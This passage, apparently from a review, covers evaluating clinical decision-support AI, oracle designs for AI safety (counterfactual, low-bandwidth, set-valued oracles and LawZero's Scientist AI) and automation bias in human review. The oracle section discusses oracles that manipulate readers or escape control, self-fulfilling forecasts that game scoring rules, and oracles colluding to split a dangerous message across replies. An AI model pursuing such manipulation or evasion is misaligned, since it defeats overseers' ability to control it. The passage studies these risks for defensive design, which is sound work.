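The trial estimated that the warnings reduced the risk of death by 17%, but the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 30%. Lin and colleagues could not establish exactly how the warnings saved lives. They disclose that several of them may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software.

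### Measuring what happens to patients

Accuracy monitoring is still worth doing because a sudden fall in AUROC or calibration may reveal a broken data feed, a new kind of patient or a change in how doctors record a disease. But these measures can also fall because staff acted on a warning and saved lives, and they can hold steady or rise when using the model leads to more deaths. To tell these cases apart, a hospital has to know how staff responded to the predictions and how those responses affected patients.

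Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue, however, that regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus mainly on predictive performance. They say this is true of the US guiding principles they reviewed, and that the European Medicines Agency's paper on AI in medicines recommends monitoring only predictive performance. A company could follow such a plan and report good results for the radiotherapy model every year.

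Comparing patients' outcomes before and after deployment is more informative, though a new drug or a mild flu season could also explain a change. The best test is a cluster-randomised trial, in which chance decides which doctors, wards or hospitals use the model. Randomising whole wards helps prevent doctors from applying what they learn from the model's warnings to patients in the comparison group. In the radiotherapy example, a trial would have revealed the harm despite the higher AUROC, because 40% of patients would have survived in hospitals using the model and 50% in the others.

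Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A result from one hospital may also not hold in another with different patients or treatments. These are good reasons to use other methods alongside trials, but a fast, cheap check of accuracy does not measure how using the model affects patients.

A model can avoid this problem by predicting what would happen under each available treatment. The radiotherapy model would then predict that patients with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance of survival with treatment and 20% without it, while those with slow-growing tumours have a 60% chance either way. The right choice would be obvious. But the hospital had always treated everyone, so its records could not be used to estimate the 20%, just as the pneumonia records could not show what happened to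 patients sent home. Even a far more capable system would need other evidence, ideally from a trial of the treatment.

Few trials have measured whether AI advice helps patients. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched five databases for studies of AI advice in live use on general medical wards and in similar settings. They found nine, six of them randomised. The advice consistently improved how care was delivered, for example by getting antibiotics to patients sooner. Only one of the randomised trials, the Taiwanese study of death warnings, had deaths as its main outcome.

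Another trial shows why a promising model still needs this kind of test. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested software that looks for signs of a weakly pumping heart in hospital patients. In the AI group, 17.1% of patients had a heart ultrasound, compared with 17.3% of the others. Death rates did not differ significantly either, at 4.3% and 4.5%. Deaths were a secondary outcome, so the trial may have missed a modest benefit. But the software did not lead to more scans, which is the most obvious way it could have helped patients.

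## Oracle designs that allow for the reader's reaction

An oracle scored on what happens after people read its answer can score higher by choosing answers that come true because people act on them, as in the ECMO example. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe the same incentive in a system that predicts share prices. If investors trust it enough, a forecast that a company's shares will be worthless in a week may bankrupt the company and earn the system full reward.

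### Why an honest score stops working

Designers normally use a proper scoring rule to encourage honest forecasts. A scoring rule gives a forecast a numerical score based on the eventual outcome, and it is proper if the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimates.

Suppose an oracle believes that a bank has a 30% chance of failing. It reports a probability p, and the outcome counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the oracle expects to lose

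0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p.

Suppose an oracle believes that a bank has a 30% chance of failing and reports a probability p. If the penalty is the distance between p and the outcome (1 if the bank fails, 0 if it doesn't), the oracle expects to lose 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p. This is smallest at p = 0, so the oracle does best by saying that the bank cannot fail. If the penalty is the square of the distance, the oracle expects to lose 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is smallest at p = 0.3, its real belief. The squared penalty is therefore proper, unlike the plain distance, because the oracle does best by reporting what it believes. The logarithmic score that developers use to train language models is also proper.

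All this assumes that the chance of failure stays at 30% whatever the oracle reports. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

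p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) are self-consistent, meaning they are still correct after people read them. The table compares their squared penalties with the penalty for announcing that a run is certain.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run once published | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
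| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The oracle scores best by announcing that a bank run is certain. This forecast slightly overstates the probability of a run and makes the bank's failure almost certain, but it scores better than an accurate forecast of 10% because near-certain outcomes are easier to predict.

The example is typical. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probability it brings about, whichever smooth proper scoring rule the designers use. The more strongly the outcome reacts to the forecast, the larger the error can be. If the forecast's influence is limited, designers can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like for yes-or-no questions, but not for questions with more than two possible outcomes. In simulations with the squared penalty, errors of more than 5–10% were common.

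Even a rule that guaranteed self-consistent forecasts would not be enough. Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same penalty in the table, but the bank will probably survive after only one of them.

### Rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. They make the very pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get the greatest possible reward by escaping human control, and that at least one thing it could say would lead people to release it.

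After the oracle has answered, chance decides what happens next. Usually the system shuts down at once with a reward of zero, and only then do people see the answer. Occasionally the answer goes to an automated judge instead, and no human ever sees it. The judge waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity people asked about, o is the oracle's answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer goes unread and 0 otherwise. If answers go unread with probability e, the oracle's expected reward is

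e × (expected value of S(F, o), given that nobody reads o).

The oracle cannot change e, and its answer cannot change F if nobody reads it, so the oracle faces an ordinary forecasting problem in which a proper scoring rule works as intended. The best answer is E(F | unread), the expected value of F given that the answer goes unread. An answer that tricked people into releasing the oracle would earn nothing, because people could see it only after the oracle had received a score of zero. The design also removes any reward for flattery, since readers' reactions do not affect the score.

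Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast went unread, each company earned a fixed base profit. When investors and customers saw the forecast, the company earned 70% of its base profit plus 60% of whatever the network had predicted. Take a company with a base profit of 6. The network learns to predict 6, and once people have read this the company earns

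0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because every profitable company did 30% better than forecast. A forecast x that stayed true after publication would have to satisfy x = 4.2 + 0.6x, which gives 10.5. Developers could reach that figure by repeatedly retraining the network on the outcomes of published forecasts. Its forecast would then rise from 6 to 7.8, 8.9 and 9.5, and eventually settle at 10.5.

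The better number depends on what the reader wants to know. An investor who cares only about next year's profit needs 10.5. Someone deciding whether the company is any good may prefer 6, since the other 4.5 would exist only because of the oracle's prediction.

The design suits warnings particularly well. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions they can then prevent from coming true. In the earlier example of dangerously low blood pressure, a counterfactual oracle would keep reporting the 40% risk that high-scoring patients face when staff see no warning, and the patients saved by its warnings would not count as errors.

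An oracle that is scored only on its unread answers can be asked only questions that an automated judge can settle. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, the oracle has an incentive to answer well only if doctors test the treatment even when its answer goes unread. The judge must be impossible to manipulate. People also must not put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is withheld, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer. Learning is also slow, because if one answer in 100 goes unread, 5,000 questions provide only 50 scored answers.

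Holtman describes a version that doesn't discard any real answers. The oracle plans its answer in an internal model of the world where people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real world. Unlike a design that leaves some real answers unread, this one never observes what people do after seeing a blank screen, so it has to infer their reaction from other evidence, such as how they behaved after getting an answer to an unrelated question.

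### The comparison with withheld alerts

A hospital can do something similar by withholding its software's alerts for a random group of patients, much as the Taiwanese trial of warnings about patients' risk of death did. In both cases, answers are withheld at random, so the outcomes without them provide a baseline that no answer has influenced.

The hospital, however, compares the two groups to find out whether alerts help patients. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. It could predict outcomes perfectly in those cases for years while decisions based on its other answers did harm, as in the radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues. Its users would still need to run the hospital's comparison separately.

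A forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it also assumes usual care, which the reader may be thinking of changing. For a pneumonia patient with asthma, a counterfactual oracle would report the same misleadingly low risk as the earlier pneumonia models, because doctors would still send most such patients to intensive care when its answers went unread. The design removes the incentive to give a misleading answer, but it does not supply the missing evidence about how these patients would fare without intensive care.

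Withholding a warning can itself change how people behave. A nurse who sees no alert may assume that the patient is fine when the hospital has suppressed a warning. Patients without alerts may then get less attention than they would have had before the hospital bought the software, in which case their outcomes no longer show what would happen without it. Readers of an oracle can more easily tell when an answer has been withheld, because the screen is blank.

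Withholding answers is also far easier when the case is one patient among thousands than when the question arises only once. A newspaper that asks whether a particular bank will fail has no second bank to compare it with. If the newspaper discards the answer unread, it gets one scored forecast and no warning. A hospital can stop withholding alerts once a trial has shown that they save lives, but the users of a counterfactual oracle must leave some answers unread for as long as it keeps learning, including answers to important questions.

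### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no. The oracle may still have an incentive to persuade people to release it, but no answer on the list would achieve this.

People always read this oracle's answers, so it can be rewarded for its answers to questions that nobody could have answered correctly in advance. For example, a funder could ask which of several research projects is most promising, pay for the recommended project and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

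An oracle's reward must depend only on its current answer, since an oracle that planned ahead could spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking replies. Several oracles could do the same together. Suppose the designers trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 answers, but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Unless they can check the first half before requesting the second, the two halves might combine into a message that neither oracle could have sent alone.

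Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers does not prevent self-fulfilling ones. An oracle that picks the share most likely to rise may be right because investors buy whatever it picks. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it, but identifying those questions may take a lot of knowledge.

Hospitals have experience with low-bandwidth advice. A sepsis alarm can convey only whether a patient is at risk, and Epic's alarm was still poor at detecting sepsis that doctors had missed. Practice Fusion's opioid alert offered a menu of nine options that a drug company had helped to write. Limiting an oracle to a list of possible answers makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate people, but gives more influence to whoever writes the list.

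### Answers for a world in which somebody reads them

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world. The answer assumes that nobody will read it, and anyone who has read it knows that this assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, they need to know what will happen now that they have read the answer.

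Several answers may pass this test. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely a start-up is to succeed. Investors will see the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. An answer of 0.1 makes the chance of success 0.1, and an answer of 0.9 makes it 0.9. An answer of 0.8 is also self-consistent but unstable, because a slightly different answer would move the chance of success towards 0.1 or 0.9.

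Scoring an oracle's forecast against the outcome does not determine which forecast it will give. In Heitzig's formula for this example, the start-up has a 5% chance of success if the oracle announces certain failure and a 95% chance if it announces certain success. The expected squared penalty is 0.05 either way, so the oracle could score equally well by making the company likely to fail or likely to succeed. Heitzig worries that a capable system might use this freedom to favour outcomes it happened to prefer.

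The proposed remedy is for the oracle to report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, so that it has nothing to choose. If the founder and investors narrow the set to any part of it and act on that part, the resulting chance of success must also lie in the set. Every number in the set must be the result of acting on some part of it. A theorem from lattice theory, the mathematics of ordered collections, guarantees that a smallest such set always exists, and the oracle reports that one.

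The calculation starts from the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer, which is 40% in Heitzig's example. Announcing 40% would lower the chance to 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to 23%, and so on down to 10%, which is self-fulfilling. The smallest range runs from the starting point to this self-fulfilling value if people react smoothly, better forecasts never make success less likely, and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the numbers within it. The oracle would then answer "10% to 40%". If no one's reaction affects the outcome, the range shrinks to a single probability, so the founder gets an ordinary forecast.

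The rule takes away the oracle's discretion, but the oracle's answer can still be damaging. After reading "10% to 40%", the founder has at best a 40% chance of success, although a forecast of 90% would also have been self-fulfilling. A counterfactual oracle would do little better, since it would say 40% and the chance would drop to 31%. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value. Here it gives 10% to 90%, which favors none of those values but is of little help to the founder. The paper leaves open which version is better. Both versions also require the oracle to predict reactions to many answers it never gives, and those predictions cannot be tested against events.

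When an answer affects the outcome only through a decision, the oracle can predict what would follow from each option instead of making a single forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the infections and a lower one allows them, so no single forecast can be correct. The oracle can still correctly predict many infections without distancing and few with it.

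Such conditional forecasts are hard to reward, because people see the outcome of only the option they choose. Suppose that treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 10%. If the oracle forecasts honestly, doctors choose A and its expected squared penalty is 0.25. If it falsely reports that A cures only 5%, doctors choose B, nobody tests the claim about A, and the expected penalty falls to 0.09 because B's outcome is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail for forecasts that affect outcomes, even when the forecasts are conditional. One remedy they propose is to base the oracle's reward partly on how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker. That would correct the incentive in this example, but it would also give the oracle a stake in what happens, which many people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

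### Scientist AI

LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to have no such stake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier plan that resembled the counterfactual oracle. The system could predict what would happen in a simulated world where it did not exist or had no effect, and a guardrail could withhold a prediction that might, for example, sway an election. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design in which the system does take the effects of its answers into account, though not in training.

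The design starts by separating claims from facts in the training data. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as something somebody said. For instance, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Whether the Earth really is accelerating upwards is a separate, hidden variable, and the predictor has to estimate its probability from all the evidence. Training on such data is meant to teach the system to explain what people say without imitating them.

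This approach could help with some of the failures in hospitals. Watson for Oncology learned one or two specialists' preferences as correct answers, and Epic's first sepsis model treated a bill for sepsis as proof of the disease. Such a predictor would record that a doctor had recommended a drug or that a hospital had sent a bill, and would separately estimate whether the drug worked or the patient was ill. It would still need evidence for those estimates, which Watson's invented patients could not have supplied. The paper specifies what separating claims from facts must achieve but does not give a finished method.

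The predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining some starting assumptions with a fixed body of data. Training must not reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers, whether real, predicted or desired. Developers must not even choose between two trained versions by checking which made fewer errors after release. They may add later events to the data for a future predictor, but only as ordinary records. If those records do not show which patients' doctors saw a forecast, the next predictor could presumably still mistake the results of pessimistic forecasts for the natural course of a disease.

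Separate software, called the scaffold, selects which answers to release. It can query the predictor about what would happen if a particular forecast were published, and look for one that would still be correct after publication. If several forecasts would be, it has to choose by criteria that people have written down and can audit, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm. For the start-up, such a criterion might select 90%. Heitzig suggests using the smallest self-consistent set at this step, because it leaves nothing to judgement.

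The scaffold also includes a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm compared with giving no answer, and it withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. The measure is proportional, so a rise in the probability of harm from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 50% to 67%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this treats silence as safe and that cases where silence is risky need separate analysis. A sepsis warning is such a case. The guardrail also relies on the same predictor that produces the answer, so if the predictor misses a drug's risk of fatal bleeding, it may recommend the drug and then rate the recommendation as safe.

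### The safety bound

The paper's main theorem concerns the danger that training might happen to produce a predictor that causes serious harm despite the guardrail. It sorts all possible predictors into groups according to how far they are from the honest posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the most that training can multiply that share within a group. At every stage of training,

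chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These figures are invented, because nobody can calculate the real ones in practice. The argument depends on whether R and C are both small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10 to the power of 20,000 would make them all. They offer this calculation as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption because one shared flaw can produce the same error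 in thousands of conversations, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, and so does not directly favour dangerous ones. It might still favour them by accident, if the features it selects for correlate with dangerous errors. Testers could disprove a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but finding none would not prove the estimate right.

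The case for safety also requires that nobody has rigged the data or the starting assumptions to produce a harmful result, and that the honest posterior is safe when used with the guardrail. The second condition could fail because many answers that are each acceptable might add up to something harmful.

LawZero presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. That is plausible for the danger the theorem addresses, because a predictor with a hidden agenda would have to give inaccurate estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, malicious queries, agents that developers build on top of the predictor, or the interaction of several predictors.

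Most documented failures of decision-support systems fall under these exclusions. The theorem covers only hidden goals, whereas the asthma rule was an honest mistake and Practice Fusion's alert was deliberate misuse by the people who controlled the software. Hidden goals are a reasonable priority for a group worried about superintelligence, but a hospital choosing an oracle would need other protection against the failures it is most likely to meet.

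### Which failures each design addresses

| Design | Failures it addresses | Failures it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Self-fulfilling answers, flattery and manipulation; useful warnings that later look wrong | Harm from what readers do with the answer; forecasts that assume usual care |
| Low-bandwidth oracle | Long persuasive messages; instructions that could help the oracle escape | Self-fulfilling answers; lists that favour whoever wrote them |
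| Set-valued oracle | An oracle's freedom to choose among self-fulfilling answers | Ranges too wide to be useful; answers that steer people towards a bad outcome |
| Conditional forecasts | Predictions that fail because people act on them | False claims about options nobody chooses; options with no evidence |
| Scientist AI | Claims treated as facts; flattery; hidden goals | Honest mistakes; misuse; agents built on the predictor |

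Designers could combine some of these approaches. For example, a counterfactual oracle could choose from a short list, and Scientist AI already uses a form of conditional forecast when it predicts what would happen if it released an answer. With any combination, users would have to choose the right question themselves. A health system that asked any of these oracles about costs when it cared about illness would still get a biased list of patients.

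## Overtrust and the limits of human review

The oracle designs in the previous section all leave a person to decide what to do with the answer. If people could reliably tell good advice from bad, most of the failures described so far would do little damage. The FDA's criteria for advisory software rely on professionals to make this distinction, but studies since the 1990s have found that people are much worse at reviewing automated advice than the FDA seems to assume.

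Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice, or on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. It causes errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice that other information contradicts, and errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

### The flight-simulator experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flying task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The volunteers were 80 students, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Skitka describes what appears to be the same experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students steered with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the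 right button at each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced the events, but it stayed silent at six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six, even though the information they needed was on the same screen.

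The aid was still worth having, as the average number of correct responses shows. The middle row follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 that it missed or got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

It is easy to mistake reasonable reliance on a good adviser for automation bias. Here the aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled correctly and cost about 0.52 for each one it didn't. If q is the share of events it handles correctly, the aid improves the total when

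0.13q > 0.52(1 − q), or q > 0.80.

This aid handled 88% of events correctly, so if all events matter equally, the students were right to use it. Their mistake was to neglect the gauges. They scored 88.7%, and someone who obeyed the aid blindly would have scored 88%. Relying on an aid becomes a bias when people don't use better evidence that is close at hand.

The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Overestimating the aid does not explain the errors, because the students thought it announced about 81% of events when it actually announced 94%.

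When a decision-support system is rarely wrong, its benefits can outweigh the errors it causes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the model's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and pathologists' diagnoses improved more often than they got worse.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Professionals overtrust automated advice too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

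| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the images that came with wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, warns that the figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the system was simulated. The experiment also had no unaided readings for comparison. Some of the gap must exist because correct suggestions helped, so the gap probably overstates the harm from wrong ones.

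A newer experiment did measure the same readers without help. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. The study was a small pilot, and the tool missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, which may be far more than it would miss in routine screening. Still, the result is a clear case of trained readers making omission errors with a real product.

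Eye-tracking data suggest that laziness is not the whole explanation. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers' eyes settled on the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without the tool, a small change next to the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Alberdi et al. (2009) had already objected to the word "over-reliance", arguing that it misdescribes some of these errors and can lead to the wrong remedy. A reader may look at a tumour and still judge it harmless, partly because the software did not mark it.

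Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

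Doctors also make such errors with real patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

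### Alarms that people ignore

People can also make the opposite mistake and disregard advice they should have followed. In a well-known example, doctors dismiss most of the drug-safety warnings that prescribing software displays. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing alerts after seeing too many false ones.

In the hourly test around Boston, Epic's sepsis model raised 24 false alerts for every true one, so a nurse who ignored them all would be right 96% of the time. If each alert took five minutes to check, the nurse would spend about two hours finding one patient who needed help. Ignoring the alerts is a fairly reasonable response to this workload, but it means missing the one patient in 25 who needs help.

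Fewer alerts would mean less fatigue but more missed cases, and the mammography experiment suggests that readers do badly on cases the tool misses. They coped much better with false alarms. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the tool and only 21% without it. This is surprising, but the tool's low scores for some marks may have reassured them. On one normal image, it scored its marks 10 and 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who wrongly suspected cancer fell from six to two. The researchers advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers without adding marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images with no marks to 34 seconds for images with four or more. That would require a more accurate model, because lowering the threshold alone would add marks.

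Some people reject an algorithm's advice even when they know it is better than their own judgement. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) call this algorithm aversion in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and say it typically begins when someone sees the algorithm make a mistake. In the experiments they review, people relied on an algorithm less after watching it repeat an error, and more when they had some control over its output.

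Doctors with alert fatigue can still be misled by wrong alerts. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing increased prescribing errors overall. Staff on the same ward can therefore dismiss useful warnings and act on some of the false ones.

### Correct answers that users did not get

An adviser can also have the right answer and fail to communicate it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache. Participants named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web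 search or their own knowledge.

Most of the models' medical knowledge got lost along the way.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| A model reads the full scenario and answers alone | 91–99% |
| A model talks to a participant and mentions a relevant condition | 66–73% |
| The participant includes one in the final answer | under 35% |

People without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who used one. The models alone chose the correct next step 56.3% of the time, but participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

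The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

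Users then chose poorly among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than at random.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. The participants were also not ill. But higher test scores alone would not be grounds to expect better results, because the models' scores on medical exam questions did not reliably predict how well participants did with them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions, while participants using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did not predict the participants' results either. An oracle's designers would therefore have to test it with the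 people who will use it.

### Why teams often do worse than the adviser

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a systematic review and meta-analysis of many experiments, found that human-AI combinations performed worse on average than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. This was the average result even though a doctor and a machine, for example, make different mistakes and so should in principle do better together than either does alone.

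Later trials with language models mostly fit this pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested doctors with and without GPT-4. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that access to the model did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, although the model did well by itself. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

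*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show where a physician working with an AI loses the advantage of the pairing. The study asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from CORA, a language model that searches medical literature, and could change their answers. The last two figures below are calculated from the study's counts.

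| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 70.8% |
| Physicians with CORA | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 87.5% |
| A perfect judge of which of the two was right | 94.0% |

The physicians improved a great deal, but they would have done even better if they had always accepted CORA's answer. They rejected CORA's correct answer 61 times when their own was wrong, and abandoned their own correct answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. So in this study, too little trust caused more errors than too much. The errors from overtrust may still worry a hospital more, because those patients would have been better off if the physician had never seen the advice.

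### The child-welfare call workers

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a case in which reviewers did much better. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline a risk score to help workers decide which calls to investigate. The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the chance that a child would later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. For calls with the highest predicted risk of removal, the software displayed "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

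A software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so workers sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. Most of these scores were only slightly off. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers did, using 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

The workers clearly used the tool. They investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% before the launch, while the share of all calls they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they also noticed many scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate a call that deserved the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

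Findings from social workers' visits to the families supported the workers' choices. Among investigated calls in that same range of displayed scores, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those that should not have had it. The second figure is well above the overall rate of 45%, although many of the mislabeled calls were probably fairly risky anyway. The study is good evidence that people can avoid errors of omission, but weaker evidence that they can avoid errors of commission.

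Several features of the job probably helped. The workers heard the call, which the software did not use. Where the software had zeros, they could find the correct values in the county's records, and they had time to look. They had learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues do not know whether people hired later would do as well. Finally, they had the authority to disagree, though this means little if an organisation presses its staff to follow the software.

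The other experiments lacked some of these conditions. Skitka's students had accurate gauges but were busy steering. Dratsch's radiologists had time and training, but their main evidence was the same image that the AI had supposedly rated. Bean's participants had no medical training to fall back on. The result for the doctors in Pakistan is harder to explain, since they had other resources, more than 12 minutes for each case, and complete freedom to disagree. One difference is that the call workers saw only a number, so anyone who wanted reasons had to look at the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that an explanation might have revealed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from checking the original data. Because their study looks back at a real deployment, it cannot separate the effects of these conditions.

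### How well the remedies work

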